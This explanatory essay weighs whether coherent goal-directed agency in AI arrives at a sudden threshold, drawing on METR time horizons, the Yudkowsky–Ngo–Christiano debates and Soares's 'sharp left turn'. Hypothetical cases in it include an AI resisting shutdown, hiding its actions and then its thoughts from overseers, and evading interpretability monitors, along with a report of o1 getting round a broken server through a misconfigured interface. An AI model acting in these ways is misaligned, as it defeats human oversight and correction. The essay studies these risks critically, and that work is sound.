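# Whether coherent, goal-directed agency in AI arrives at a threshold

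## What a threshold in agency would be

An agency threshold is a hypothetical level of ability in artificial intelligence (AI) at which a small further improvement would turn a collection of separate skills into general planning and sharply increase what the system can do. Before crossing it, a system would write code, answer questions and play games using largely unrelated skills, but afterward the same system could work out how to reach almost any goal. Some AI safety researchers expect such a threshold and think much of the danger from AI lies just past it, since lessons from weaker systems might no longer apply. Others think AI will never pass through such a point.

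### Heuristics and planners

Suppose a woman drives to work by the same route every day, turning left at the church and right at the petrol station. Her habit is a heuristic, a learned response that works in familiar situations without any search over outcomes. One morning the road past the church is closed. If she knows only the memorised route, she's stuck. If she also has a mental map of the town, she can plan, which means trying out routes on the map, discarding those that don't reach the office, and picking one that does.

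It can be hard for a passenger to tell whether the driver is working out a detour or remembering one. After twenty years in the same town, she may have memorised a detour for every closure and no longer need to search. The passenger could tell the difference only at a closure the driver had never met.

Planning can also be narrow. The navigation software on her phone finds routes better than she does, but it will never suggest that she go home and join the meeting by phone. She can think of that because whatever mechanism she uses to search through roads also works for trains and phone calls. A general planner is a single mechanism that searches for sequences of actions towards a goal and works across unrelated domains.

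The passenger's difficulty also arises with AI. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that defends a strong form of the threshold claim, gives an example. When a language model is told that the nonsense word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 plus vulpnftj, it answers 2, although that word almost certainly never served as a variable in its training data. The essay's explanation is that the model has a ready-made slot for a variable's name and fills it in, and that it does everything else with similar templates at higher levels of abstraction. On this account, the model adapts only in ways that training had already laid down. That may or may not be true of current models, and the correct answer doesn't settle it, because a model that had learned something new on the spot would also answer 2.

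### Agency comes in degrees

Agency, or goal-directedness, is the degree to which a system selects actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. The driver who consults her mental map shows more of it than the driver who repeats a habit, and many cases fall in between. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) lists four characteristics associated with more agency: how much of the method the designers leave open, how directly the system affects the world without human involvement, how far it acts as if built for one measurable objective, and how coherent its decisions are over a long period. A system can have a lot of one without having much of another. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) bases a formal measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an agent is whatever we can usefully predict by treating it as rational. Roughly, a system scores higher the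 more we can improve our predictions of it by assuming that it is pursuing some quantity.

If agency is a matter of degree, a threshold would have to be a point on the scale where a little more agency starts to make a large difference, rather than the point where agency first appears.

The ability to plan is also separate from the tendency to pursue goals of one's own. The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi, which takes a destination from its passenger and works out how to get there. It may plan very well, but it has no destination of its own. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats generating one's own goals as part of autonomy and distinguishes it from how effective or general a system is. Knowledge is separable from goals too. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*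 (2025), a model that has only learned to reproduce the statistics of human text is not goal-directed, and typically becomes so through later training.

The threshold claim is primarily about the ability to pursue goals coherently. Even the LessWrong essay, which holds that general reasoning always needs some objective, allows that the objective could be anything. So a system past the threshold might pursue only what its users ask for. Arguing that it would also acquire aims of its own requires premises beyond the threshold claim.

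### How a language-model agent works

Most of the current evidence comes from language-model agents, which developers build in stages. They first pretrain a large neural network on a vast quantity of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before. The resulting model has learned a great deal but only continues text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Where a program can check the answer, this method has made models better at multi-step planning and tool use, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains.

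To let the model act, developers wrap it in a harness, which is software that supplies tools, memory and context. The model writes text in an agreed format that names an action, such as running a certain program. The harness runs the program and returns the output as new text, which the model reads before naming the next action. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) repeats the common definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Agentic Large Language Models*, the textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness determines what the model sees, what it may do, what persists between steps and, as *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) adds, how the agent detects and repairs errors. Changing the harness around the same model can make a sixfold difference on the same benchmark, according to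 *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026). An agent's performance could therefore jump without any change in the neural network inside it.

A threshold in agency would be a jump in effective capability, meaning what a system can accomplish from start to finish, as opposed to how well it performs each component skill. A small difference in component skill can make a large difference in effective capability. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't undo a mistake, finishes a hundred-step job about 37% of the time. A similar agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but it finishes the job about 90% of the time.

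METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has the best-known yardstick for work of some length. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, METR has professionals do each task and times them, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the agent's chance of success. With *t* for the human time a task takes, the curve has the form

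P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. *H* is the horizon, because at *t* = *H* the chance is exactly one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish them several times faster, so the figure does not mean that an agent can work unattended for two hours. The agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also counts a task as long only if it is one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times,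 whereas debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem, counts as a long task.

The horizon is therefore a fair measure of effective capability, within limits. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear success criteria. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people at work often have to decide what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. In Lee's summary of METR's figures, the horizon rises from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 figure is 5 to 66 hours.

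### The claim and its three versions

The threshold claim is that a system's separate skills become integrated, so that one planning process draws on all of them, and that this causes a much larger jump in effective capability than one would expect from the last small improvement. Both parts are needed because a new tool might cause a jump without integrating any skills, and a system might integrate its skills but gain only a little capability.

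Smooth underlying progress can still lead to a threshold. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. Adding a little uranium smoothly raises the number of new neutrons each neutron produces from just below one to just above it. The reaction dies out if that number stays below one, but grows exponentially once it is above one. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that METR's fairly smooth curve doesn't rule out a threshold ahead. This is logically correct, but it also means that the smooth curve isn't evidence for a threshold.

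People who hold the claim differ widely in their confidence. The LessWrong essay treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, call threshold effects their best guess but "ultimately just a guess", and say their case for danger doesn't depend on it.

At least three things could produce the jump. One is a missing core. On this view, current systems lack some compact piece of machinery, and everything changes once training assembles it. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes the core as a planning algorithm that can make plans from a model of any environment. It compares this to computers, where a fairly simple set of operations is enough to run any program, but a set that falls just short is not.

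Another candidate is error recovery, meaning that a system notices its own mistake during a task and repairs it before it ruins the result. This version requires no new mechanism. In the hundred-step job above, any mistake ruined the result. An agent that catches and repairs most of its mistakes is much more likely to finish the job, and if it does so reliably enough, the length of a task may stop mattering very much. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper in which METR introduced the time horizon, offers some support for this idea. It attributes the growth in horizons primarily to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

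The jump might also come from needing several abilities at once. Suppose that getting things done in the world takes long-term memory, planning, an understanding of other people and several more abilities, and that a serious lack of any one of them is enough to cause failure. Then a system could improve at nearly all of them for years without getting much more done, until the last one, which needn't be special, became good enough. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that human intelligence may have come together in this way, and mention memory as something AI systems could still lack.

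Different evidence would weaken these explanations. If researchers looked inside a model and found no general planner, that would be strong evidence against the missing-core explanation but almost none against the error-recovery one. The conjunction explanation would be much weaker if agents turned out to compensate for a weak ability with a strong one.

### What "sudden" could mean

In the most extreme version, the jump happens within one training run. The LessWrong essay says that a newly formed core might be weak at first, with little computing power and old heuristics overriding it most of the time, so the mechanism would change slightly before the capability did. But it also raises the concern that language models have become very skilled without much agency. A planner that formed inside such a model could use all that skill and go from weak to formidable within a few training steps,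 too quickly for anyone to study it while it was weak.

On a milder reading, a threshold separates two model generations when the new release does things that the old one could not begin to do. How sudden the change looks depends on how often anyone checks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's models show a faster rate of progress when the unreleased internal ones are included. Someone who saw only the public models could instead argue for a step change at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate, an interpretation he says the internal models rule out.

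"Sudden" can also mean sudden relative to trend. This sense is the most useful for testing the claim, but it is easy to misapply because steady exponential growth is already fast. A quantity that doubles every four months grows from one hour to a forty-hour week in under two years while staying on trend. A threshold should appear as a departure from the trend, preferably a jump, since a steeper trend has many other possible causes.

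Recursive self-improvement is one of those causes, and people often confuse it with an agency threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human intervention. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that AI does part of the research, so the next model arrives sooner, does a larger share, and brings the one after it sooner still. This feedback loop runs through a laboratory and a series of models, whereas an agency threshold concerns how the abilities of a single system fit together.

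A feedback loop in AI research and the merging of a model's skills into a general planner could each happen without the other. A laboratory might speed up its research enormously with narrow coding tools while people chose every direction, and a general planner might appear in a company that never used it for AI research. In November 2026 METR reported, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance, with human researchers still in control. This is serious evidence that a feedback loop is starting, but very little evidence about whether any one model's skills have merged into a general planner. The two could reinforce each other, since a general planner would presumably make a good researcher.

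### The rival views and the evidence

Two compatible views dispute different parts of the threshold claim. On the continuous view, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has defended, general planning may well arrive, but less capable versions arrive first and do useful work, so effective capability rises without a sudden jump. On the piecemeal view, developers build agency skill by skill and may never combine all the skills in one system. *Decomposing Agency* considers AI systems that supply particular components of agency without being full agents.

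Five kinds of evidence bear on the choice. The first is human evolution, the only known case of general intelligence emerging, though researchers dispute whether it emerged abruptly and for reasons that also apply to machines. The second is the growth in the length of tasks agents can complete, which should change slope or jump if error recovery passes a critical level. The third is the spread of ability across tasks, since a general planner should improve performance in unrelated fields together, while abilities assembled piecemeal would leave it uneven. The fourth is whether more capable systems pursue one aim more consistently or fail in more varied ways. The fifth is planning inside models, which is the most direct test and the hardest to carry out. Researchers can examine a network's internal activity for a single search process that serves many domains, but they may find many task-specific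 shortcuts instead.

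## Yudkowsky's case for a general core that arrives late

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave his reasons for expecting a missing core in a series of online conversations between September and November 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, hosted them on Discord and later published the transcripts. The first set was with Richard Ngo, a more hopeful safety researcher, and Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. In a note at the start of the transcript (Ngo and Yudkowsky 2021), Yudkowsky asks readers not to report any one of his points as his main one, because what he argues depends on where the other person is stuck. The amount he says about a point therefore doesn't reliably show how important he thinks it is.

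Yudkowsky also insisted that he was describing the kinds of mind that machine learning is likely to produce first. He thinks almost any kind of mind is possible in principle, and that someone with enough understanding could even build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5.

### Shallow and deep patterns

Yudkowsky divided learned ways of solving problems into shallow patterns, which cover cases close to the training data, and deep patterns, which capture something that many different problems share and so still work on problems that look new. He regarded GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, as a huge store of shallow patterns that overlap and combine.

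Ngo and Yudkowsky roughly agreed that a system can be tested for shallowness by giving it an example slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. Yudkowsky wanted to say that GPT-4 might learn to multiply 27 by 18 without being able to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres, but he admitted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had shown those two problems to be awkwardly close together.

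His usual example of depth is human engineering. Our ancestors chipped flint handaxes and outwitted one another, and the same mental abilities later proved good enough to build nuclear power plants. In a later exchange with Ngo on scientific reasoning, Yudkowsky said that inventing nanotechnology would include throwing away the generalisations behind one's earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. An inventor would have to do this in fields where it isn't feasible to simulate a billion training examples. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, lacked both the necessary concepts and any mechanism for inventing them.

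It is hard to know beforehand which tasks need depth. As Yudkowsky acknowledged, many people had thought Go would require deep thought, yet machines mastered it early. Driving had looked well suited to machine learning, but the last 0.1% of road conditions proved hard to handle. He observed that the tasks AI does sooner than expected tend to be those that needed less depth than expected. That is reasonable, but it means performance alone can't settle much, because any task a machine masters can be reclassified as shallow.

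### Why pursuing goals might be one simple pattern

Consequentialism, in this debate, means choosing actions by searching for those that lead to highly ranked outcomes. It has nothing to do with the ethical theory of the same name. Yudkowsky described it as a search over inputs: one function turns each input into a result, and a second function scores the result. If *R*(*a*) is the result of action *a* and *S* is the score, the search looks for an *a* that makes

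*S*(*R*(*a*))

high. The score can rank anything, from chess positions to the number of paperclips in the world.

He applied the idea broadly. A cat catches mice from many different starting positions, so something about the cat must in effect be finding movements that end with a caught mouse. But much of that search happened earlier, as evolution shaped the cat's ancestors and each failed pounce adjusted the cat's brain a little, so now it can often just look up a response. Humans also search explicitly through imagined plans, which Yudkowsky thought was part of why we have spaceships and cats do not. In his sense, both the driver with a memorised detour and the driver with a mental map are consequentialist to some extent, but a threshold in agency concerns the driver with the map.

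The pattern is simple compared with a rulebook of instructions like "if you observe this, do that". The world is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour, and the rulebook would need an enormous number of entries. A system that models the world and searches for its own actions doesn't need one. Its model may be very large, but the procedure for using it stays the same across fields. In their conversation about capability gains, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether such a procedure carries over to unfamiliar surroundings. Yudkowsky said that "the human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple," and he thought a structure so much smaller than the brain could generalise across weak similarities.

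Yudkowsky used "coherence" to mean roughly that the parts of a plan don't undo one another. Suppose someone pays five apples for an item on Monday, trades it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. Each trade may look fine by itself, but the person ends up one apple short. Training that penalises such losses pushes a system's separate parts towards working together. Soares, summarising the argument, compared a good plan to a laser, in which the photons all move in step. A plan that works in many circumstances has to keep correcting itself back towards some target. He expected a "phase shift" once AI systems could make plans that were deep and laserlike enough.

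Yudkowsky also gave a reason why training should find the general pattern. A hard problem contains many subproblems, and solving them all with one set of overlapping patterns can be easier than solving each separately. Many search orders will therefore reach the shared patterns before the separate solutions.

In comments on an essay by Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky partly explains why such a simple and useful pattern would arrive late. He argues that gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by adjusting them in small steps to reduce their errors, can memorise shallow patterns far faster than evolution can write genes, so AI can do a great deal before it needs anything deep. These claims imply that the core arrives when memorising stops being the easier way to do well. Yudkowsky gives no way to calculate when that is, and he does not show that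 the change has to happen in every field at once. If shared patterns displaced memorised ones a few fields at a time, the core could arrive without any jump.

### Red cars and blue cars

To explain why an AI that gains one ability tends to gain others, Yudkowsky described a system that learns to drive using only red cars. It will also be able to drive blue cars, though it has never seen one, because a car's color doesn't affect how it drives. Developers could try to make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but they could hardly make it good at driving red cars and incapable of driving blue ones. Similarly, he expected that an AI sufficiently superhuman at a useful task such as designing nanotechnology would by default also be good at understanding and manipulating people.

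This comparison shows what follows when two tasks have nearly everything in common, but the dispute is over whether engineering and manipulation do. In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky suggested that people who don't know how abilities work imagine them as more separate than they are. Ngo pointed out that ignorance can also make us lump abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that any mind must both see and hear.

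### Ngo's objections

Ngo doubted that understanding the world had to come with the pursuit of goals. Humans evolved while acting to survive. Their genes also carry little of what parents know, a limit he called the genomic bottleneck, so each child has to learn about the world afresh, which favours an ability to take on new tasks. Neural networks face neither pressure, and GPT-3 could do some reasoning without being very agentic. Yudkowsky accepted both differences between humans and networks, but replied that GPT-3 ran on memorised shallow patterns and so wasn't much of a guide to deeper systems.

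Ngo and Yudkowsky also considered a system that only writes plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky allowed that it might be somewhat safer, but argued that if someone gave it the actual world as its hypothetical, it would produce real plans without any internal change. This seems right about the system's abilities, since it can plan even if it only writes its plans down. But it doesn't answer Ngo's original doubt, which was whether a system could understand a great deal without planning much.

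Ngo also gave the example of theorem provers, arguing that an AI could become far better than humans at proving theorems without having goals about the real world. Yudkowsky conceded much of this. Human mathematicians pursue goals, proving smaller results on the way to larger ones, but he thought a separate search program could guide an AI's proofs in the same way, as one guides play in AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system. Such a prover might be very strong without being able to reflect on itself. He thought science was more dangerous, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to distinguish between them.

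Ngo answered that modelling the real world is a matter of degree, and that some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics. Yudkowsky was less interested in the amount of modelling than in the facilities it requires. He said that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine isn't very different from asking them for a hundred million. The analogy illustrates threshold thinking well, but it works because a half-built vaccine factory is useless, whereas Ngo was claiming that a system can have a little of the ability to reason about its effects on the world.

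Even if deep patterns eventually produce dangerous agents, systems might become useful well before their patterns are deep enough to be dangerous. Ngo imagined an agent trained on experiments lasting hours or days that loses track of what it is doing after a week, because nobody trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky mentioned Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and generalised to about 4,000. After that tenfold increase, he would not be surprised by another. He expected less than five years between roughly human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a system that could destroy the world if someone gave it more computing power.

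Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this again later in the autumn. Ngo argued that people of low intelligence and great scientists have much the same kind of brain, so if narrow AI could do better research than people of low intelligence, it would be odd for its progress to stop just short of great scientists. Yudkowsky suspected that AI without much general intelligence would stall below even the less able humans, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

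Ngo's most general objection was about how far one can rely on a single idea. Yudkowsky had earlier heavily emphasized recursive self-improvement, but deep learning then produced powerful systems without it. In their exchange on capability gains, Yudkowsky admitted that he had overlooked a duller route to rapid progress, but maintained that his argument remained true of the systems it was about. Ngo replied that such an argument also needs the premise that nothing else will come first and make it much less relevant. This seems a fair point about consequentialism too. A general core could be exactly as Yudkowsky describes and still matter less than he expects, if shallower methods achieve most of the important results before it appears.

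### Why 95% of the technology may achieve little

Christiano argued that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse one would already transform the world. Yudkowsky agreed with the first claim but didn't think the second followed from it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he wrote that a precursor can have 95% of the technology without even 10% of the impact, and he cited the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He also asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, and he pointed out that no cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin and had a tenth as many transactions. He offered these cases to show that Christiano's inference fails, and said that his concrete scenarios were not forecasts.

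His examples mix several kinds of jump. New technology may bring surprisingly large gains in ability, as he thought happened when AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, combined mostly familiar methods. An AI's surroundings may also have thresholds. For example, an AI that can conceal 95% of its actions has reason to wait and act only once it can conceal all of them. Self-improvement is a third kind, but only the first would be a threshold in agency. Amazon and Bitcoin are weak evidence for the first kind, because buyers and traders gather where others already are, which can leave a nearly identical rival with very little. Christiano disputed that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, departed much from the trend, and he thought AI would become useful step by step.

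Yudkowsky supported the point with an early version of the nuclear chain-reaction comparison. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, a single neutron leads to about 1,000 in all (1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + …), but if each produces 1.001, the total grows without limit.

In that passage Yudkowsky was discussing self-improvement, where the factor is fairly clearly the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. He named no equivalent for an agency threshold. It would have to involve a process in which each step leads to more steps, since a quantity that merely accumulates has no critical value. Learning is one candidate. Yudkowsky told Ngo that humans get their generality by learning new domains, and if each thing a system learned let it learn more than one further thing, it might eventually be able to learn any field. But developers usually fix a model's weights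 before releasing it, so whatever it learns on a job survives only in its context and its saved notes. Nobody has shown that its learning is anywhere near self-sustaining.

The comparison also helps the other side, because an agency threshold of the same kind would be predictable to someone who knew what to measure. One neutron leads to 10 in total when the multiplication factor is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, so anyone counting neutrons can see criticality approaching.

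### The pit of generality

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds AI safety work, read the early conversations and took them to describe a "pit of generality" in the space of possible minds (Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky, 2021). In his reading, an AI system that comes close enough to the edge is bound to improve catastrophically.

Yudkowsky and Tallinn settled on describing the sequence as a slide, then an edge, then a fall. Yudkowsky thought the slide might take months or perhaps a couple of years, and that the fall would not take years. In his comment, he was highly confident that systems well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would go on to become superintelligent unless someone had made them accept correction. He was less sure the further below that level a system was, but he warned against treating his uncertainty as a reason to think the edge must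 be high. He also distinguished the edge from a possible earlier, rapid rise in performance that came simply from developers adding computing power or training time.

Yudkowsky held most firmly to his claims about the fall, which involves an AI improving itself. Skills could well merge into a general planner during the slide, and he said that his model did not strongly constrain how fast the slide would go. Several years of steady progress would therefore be only mild evidence against his view. The first argument he gave for a slower rise was that AlphaGo lost a game to the champion Lee Sedol, which suggests that it had not far surpassed the human range.

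Tallinn also asked how an AI would go from plotting openly to hiding its plots. Bensinger and colleagues give Yudkowsky's answer as a series of five steps:

1. The system only repeats behaviour that worked before.
2. It can imagine a new plan, using what it has learned about the world.
3. It makes such plans over long periods.
4. It hides its actions, having worked out how humans would react to them.
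5. It hides its thoughts as well, having worked out that humans can read them.

He thought the sharpest changes were from the first step to the second and from the fourth to the fifth. Gaining the ability to imagine new plans is the closest thing in the transcripts to a specific threshold in agency. But he agreed that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and searches through it, was already at the second step, though its models didn't generalise much. MuZero was very good at games but had no general planning ability, so imagination can't be enough by itself. A jump would need a search like MuZero's combined with knowledge as broad as a language model's.

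### From adding layers to training for results

In September 2021 Yudkowsky suspected that "Stack More Layers alone", meaning making the same kind of network larger, would not turn the GPT series into a true AGI. One reason was that GPT-3 was, in Ngo's phrase, "not agentic", or, as Yudkowsky put it, that training had not found sufficiently deep patterns. When the two discussed what it would mean to turn up an AI's power, Yudkowsky said that a user can make MuZero search further ahead but that GPT-3 had no such setting.

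Developers have since done more than add layers. They train models by reinforcement learning on long tasks, and they have built models that reason at length before answering, so extra computing time can improve the answer, much as a deeper search improves MuZero's play. Both additions resemble what Yudkowsky thought was missing, so his suspicion has held up reasonably well, although nobody can say how capable models would have become with more layers alone.

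His prediction about the replacement has held up less well. He thought systems unlike the GPT series would probably reach superintelligence first. That may still happen, but so far a further stage of training has turned the same broad kind of network into useful agents. The change was also gradual, with many intermediate models as METR's time horizon grew from seconds to hours. Ngo's description of an agent that works well for hours and then loses track of what it is doing fits those models well. Yudkowsky could answer that all of them are still on the slide.

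Another of Yudkowsky's 2021 guesses is hard to score. He told Ngo he was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not write correct science papers, and he thought the same, with less confidence, about a GPT-5 that had only more layers and more training. The real GPT-5 also had reinforcement learning, so it doesn't test that guess. The two also discussed the possibility that people might find a way to get science out of shallow methods within five years. In that case, Yudkowsky would suspect that the shallow pieces had added up to something deep. This reply treats a machine that can do science as evidence of depth, and only examining its internal workings could show otherwise.

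Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with much more about training. They argue that training a model to succeed strengthens whatever inside it gets the job done. On hard and varied tasks, this includes noticing obstacles, looking for ways around them and persisting. These habits help with almost any task, so the model comes to behave as if it wanted to succeed. Their argument does not depend on the model having feelings about success, just as a chess program needs no feelings to defend its queen. They argue separately that the model may end up pursuing something its developers did not intend.

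One of their examples is o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length. In a 2024 hacking exercise, o1 had to retrieve a hidden file from a server, but a fault had kept the server from starting. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control interface, and used it to start the server with a command that printed the file.

Presumably nobody had trained o1 on that fault, so it did more than repeat a memorised answer. But hackers routinely probe a network for another way in, so a good stock of hacking heuristics could have produced this behaviour without a general planner. Training is also gradual in the book's account, with each success strengthening the useful habits a little. That is a good reason to expect agents to become more goal-directed as developers train them on harder tasks, but no particular reason to expect a jump.

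## The sharp left turn: sudden generalisation of capability

In 2022, Nate Soares, who had moderated the 2021 conversations, named this jump the "sharp left turn". He uses the term for the point where an AI system's capabilities start to work far outside its training while its alignment (its pursuit of what its developers intended) does not. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares guesses that some team will eventually build a system that masters fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less single-handedly. He thinks it probably won't need explicit training for its most skilled feats.

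Yudkowsky argued mainly that a general core exists and is simple. Soares adds a reason why a system could acquire that core without the right goals.

### An attractor with a free parameter

Suppose developers train one system on thousands of tasks, such as debugging programs, managing a simulated farm and playing strategy games. The tasks have little in common on the surface, but they reward many of the same habits, like keeping track of what is true and noticing when a plan has stopped working. Soares calls these instrumental lessons because they help with almost any aim. He thinks a simple logical structure underlies them, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie every fact about pooling and dividing apples.

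Because so many tasks push in the same direction, Soares expects training to draw systems towards the same efficient way of thinking. He compares this to sliding into a well. In mathematical terms, the well is an attractor, a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. A system needn't get far into it to be formidable. Soares thinks humans are only a little way in, since we are far better than chimpanzees at a huge range of skills but still reason quite badly in absolute terms.

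The attractor towards general capability does not determine an AI's objective. Careful reasoning is as useful for spreading a disease as for curing it. Soares therefore calls the objective a free parameter, and sees no equally strong pull towards the objectives developers would prefer.

Besides arguing that alignment might fail to keep up, Soares expects the slide to undo alignment that developers thought they already had. He illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, whose systems play video games, pursuing whatever objective the operators describe in English. The company trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, hoping that they will later accept shutdown. It also trains them not to strip-mine in Minecraft, hoping that they will avoid drastic side effects. The systems learn to answer moral questions correctly too, and the team concludes that alignment was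 easy.

Then one system's capabilities suddenly generalise. OpenMind had trained it not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, and that training still works because accurate beliefs help with any objective. But its training to accept shutdown fails, because the system can now work out that it can't achieve much after someone switches it off.

The example is more convincing about restraints than about objectives. If developers had given a system exactly the right objective, better reasoning would give it no obvious reason to change it. But accepting shutdown would interfere with almost any objective, and a better reasoner is more likely to notice this. The argument is therefore strongest for systems whose good behaviour consists of trained restraints on top of some other aim. Soares seems to expect early systems to be like this, but he doesn't show that they must be.

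### Gains from outside training

A system can move slowly towards an attractor, so the existence of one doesn't show that the turn would be fast. Soares's main support for a fast turn in the 2022 post is an analogy with human evolution. In a follow-up about other researchers' plans, Soares gives a more specific mechanism.

Soares writes the follow-up as a series of imaginary dialogues, warning that he has probably misrepresented some of the real people. In one, a fictional Vivek Hebbar objects that a system learns a little from every training update about both how to pursue an objective and which objective to pursue, so with a good enough measure of success, developers could keep training until the system was both capable and aligned. Soares replies that many of the gains will come from somewhere other than training, much as modern humans owe many of their capabilities to culture and textbooks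 rather than genes. He expects an AI to "snowball" in a similar way, picking up abilities as it goes but not alignment.

If he is right, some safeguards would stop working just when developers needed them. One proposal is to train a second system to interpret an AI's reasoning and report any deception, which developers could then train away. But training can't easily remove deception it didn't produce, and the second system may no longer be able to interpret the AI's concepts.

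Snowballing would also explain why the turn is sharp, because each gain would make the next one easier. Yudkowsky's comparison to a chain reaction depends on this kind of self-sustaining learning. Without it, Soares could be right about the attractor and the change could still take decades.

### What would change Soares's mind

Soares says he means something closer to "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", not recursive self-improvement. An AI might take a sharp left turn by redesigning itself, but humans outstrip the other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

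He also anticipates the complaint that his view is unfalsifiable because he will keep believing alignment is hard while evidence accumulates that it is easy. He replies by naming some of that evidence in advance. For example, he won't count it against his view if language models answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. More generally, he expects systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, and he thinks this will create a false sense of security. In the follow-up, he likewise discounts the close link between capability and alignment in present systems, because he doesn't expect it to last.

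Three things could persuade him. One is a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined his model. Another is seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he doesn't specify the thresholds and says only that he hopes to recognise them. The third is full superintelligence without such a turn, which he admits would come too late to be useful.

So his view is falsifiable in principle but hard to test in practice. He is specific about which findings don't count, but the only one he says would count that anyone could observe in time is vague. AI systems have passed many milestones since 2022, and his post gives no way to tell whether any was the sort he had in mind. He acknowledges part of the problem, saying that people who are sceptical now are liable to stay sceptical until it is too late, and that he finds this inconvenient.

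If Soares and his critics both expect present systems to answer moral questions well, it is legitimate to discount good answers given before the turn, because they are not evidence for either side. The same standard applies to bad behaviour. Developers who think there will never be a turn also expect some of their models to lie or ignore instructions, so such incidents are only weak evidence that a turn is coming.

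### A sudden turn and a lag in alignment

Later in 2022 a group of safety researchers divided the threat into three claims:

1. Capabilities will generalise far, so that a system performs well in new domains without any tuning for them.
2. Alignment techniques that used to work will fail during this transition.
3. People will be unable to prevent the transition or to align the system as it happens.

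The first claim has two optional additions. One is that capabilities in different domains will generalise at the same time, and the other is that this will happen in a discrete phase transition rather than continuously. Together, the additions are very close to the claim that there is an agency threshold, but none of the three main claims requires them.

A system could generalise far even if it took ten years to reach unfamiliar domains one after another. Alignment techniques could fail because a system had begun to gain abilities in a new way, even if it gained them slowly. The third claim could hold if people don't notice the transition, because it is too fast or they aren't paying attention, or if they notice but can't make enough progress on alignment in time. Speed makes both more likely, but inattention or a hard enough technical problem would be enough without it.

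The researchers mainly suggest that a rapid transition could happen if one weak skill had been holding back many others and then improved, which is similar to the conjunction explanation. For example, a system might know a great deal about computers and people but not know that it is an AI in training. Once it understands its own situation, it can use all that knowledge in its plans.

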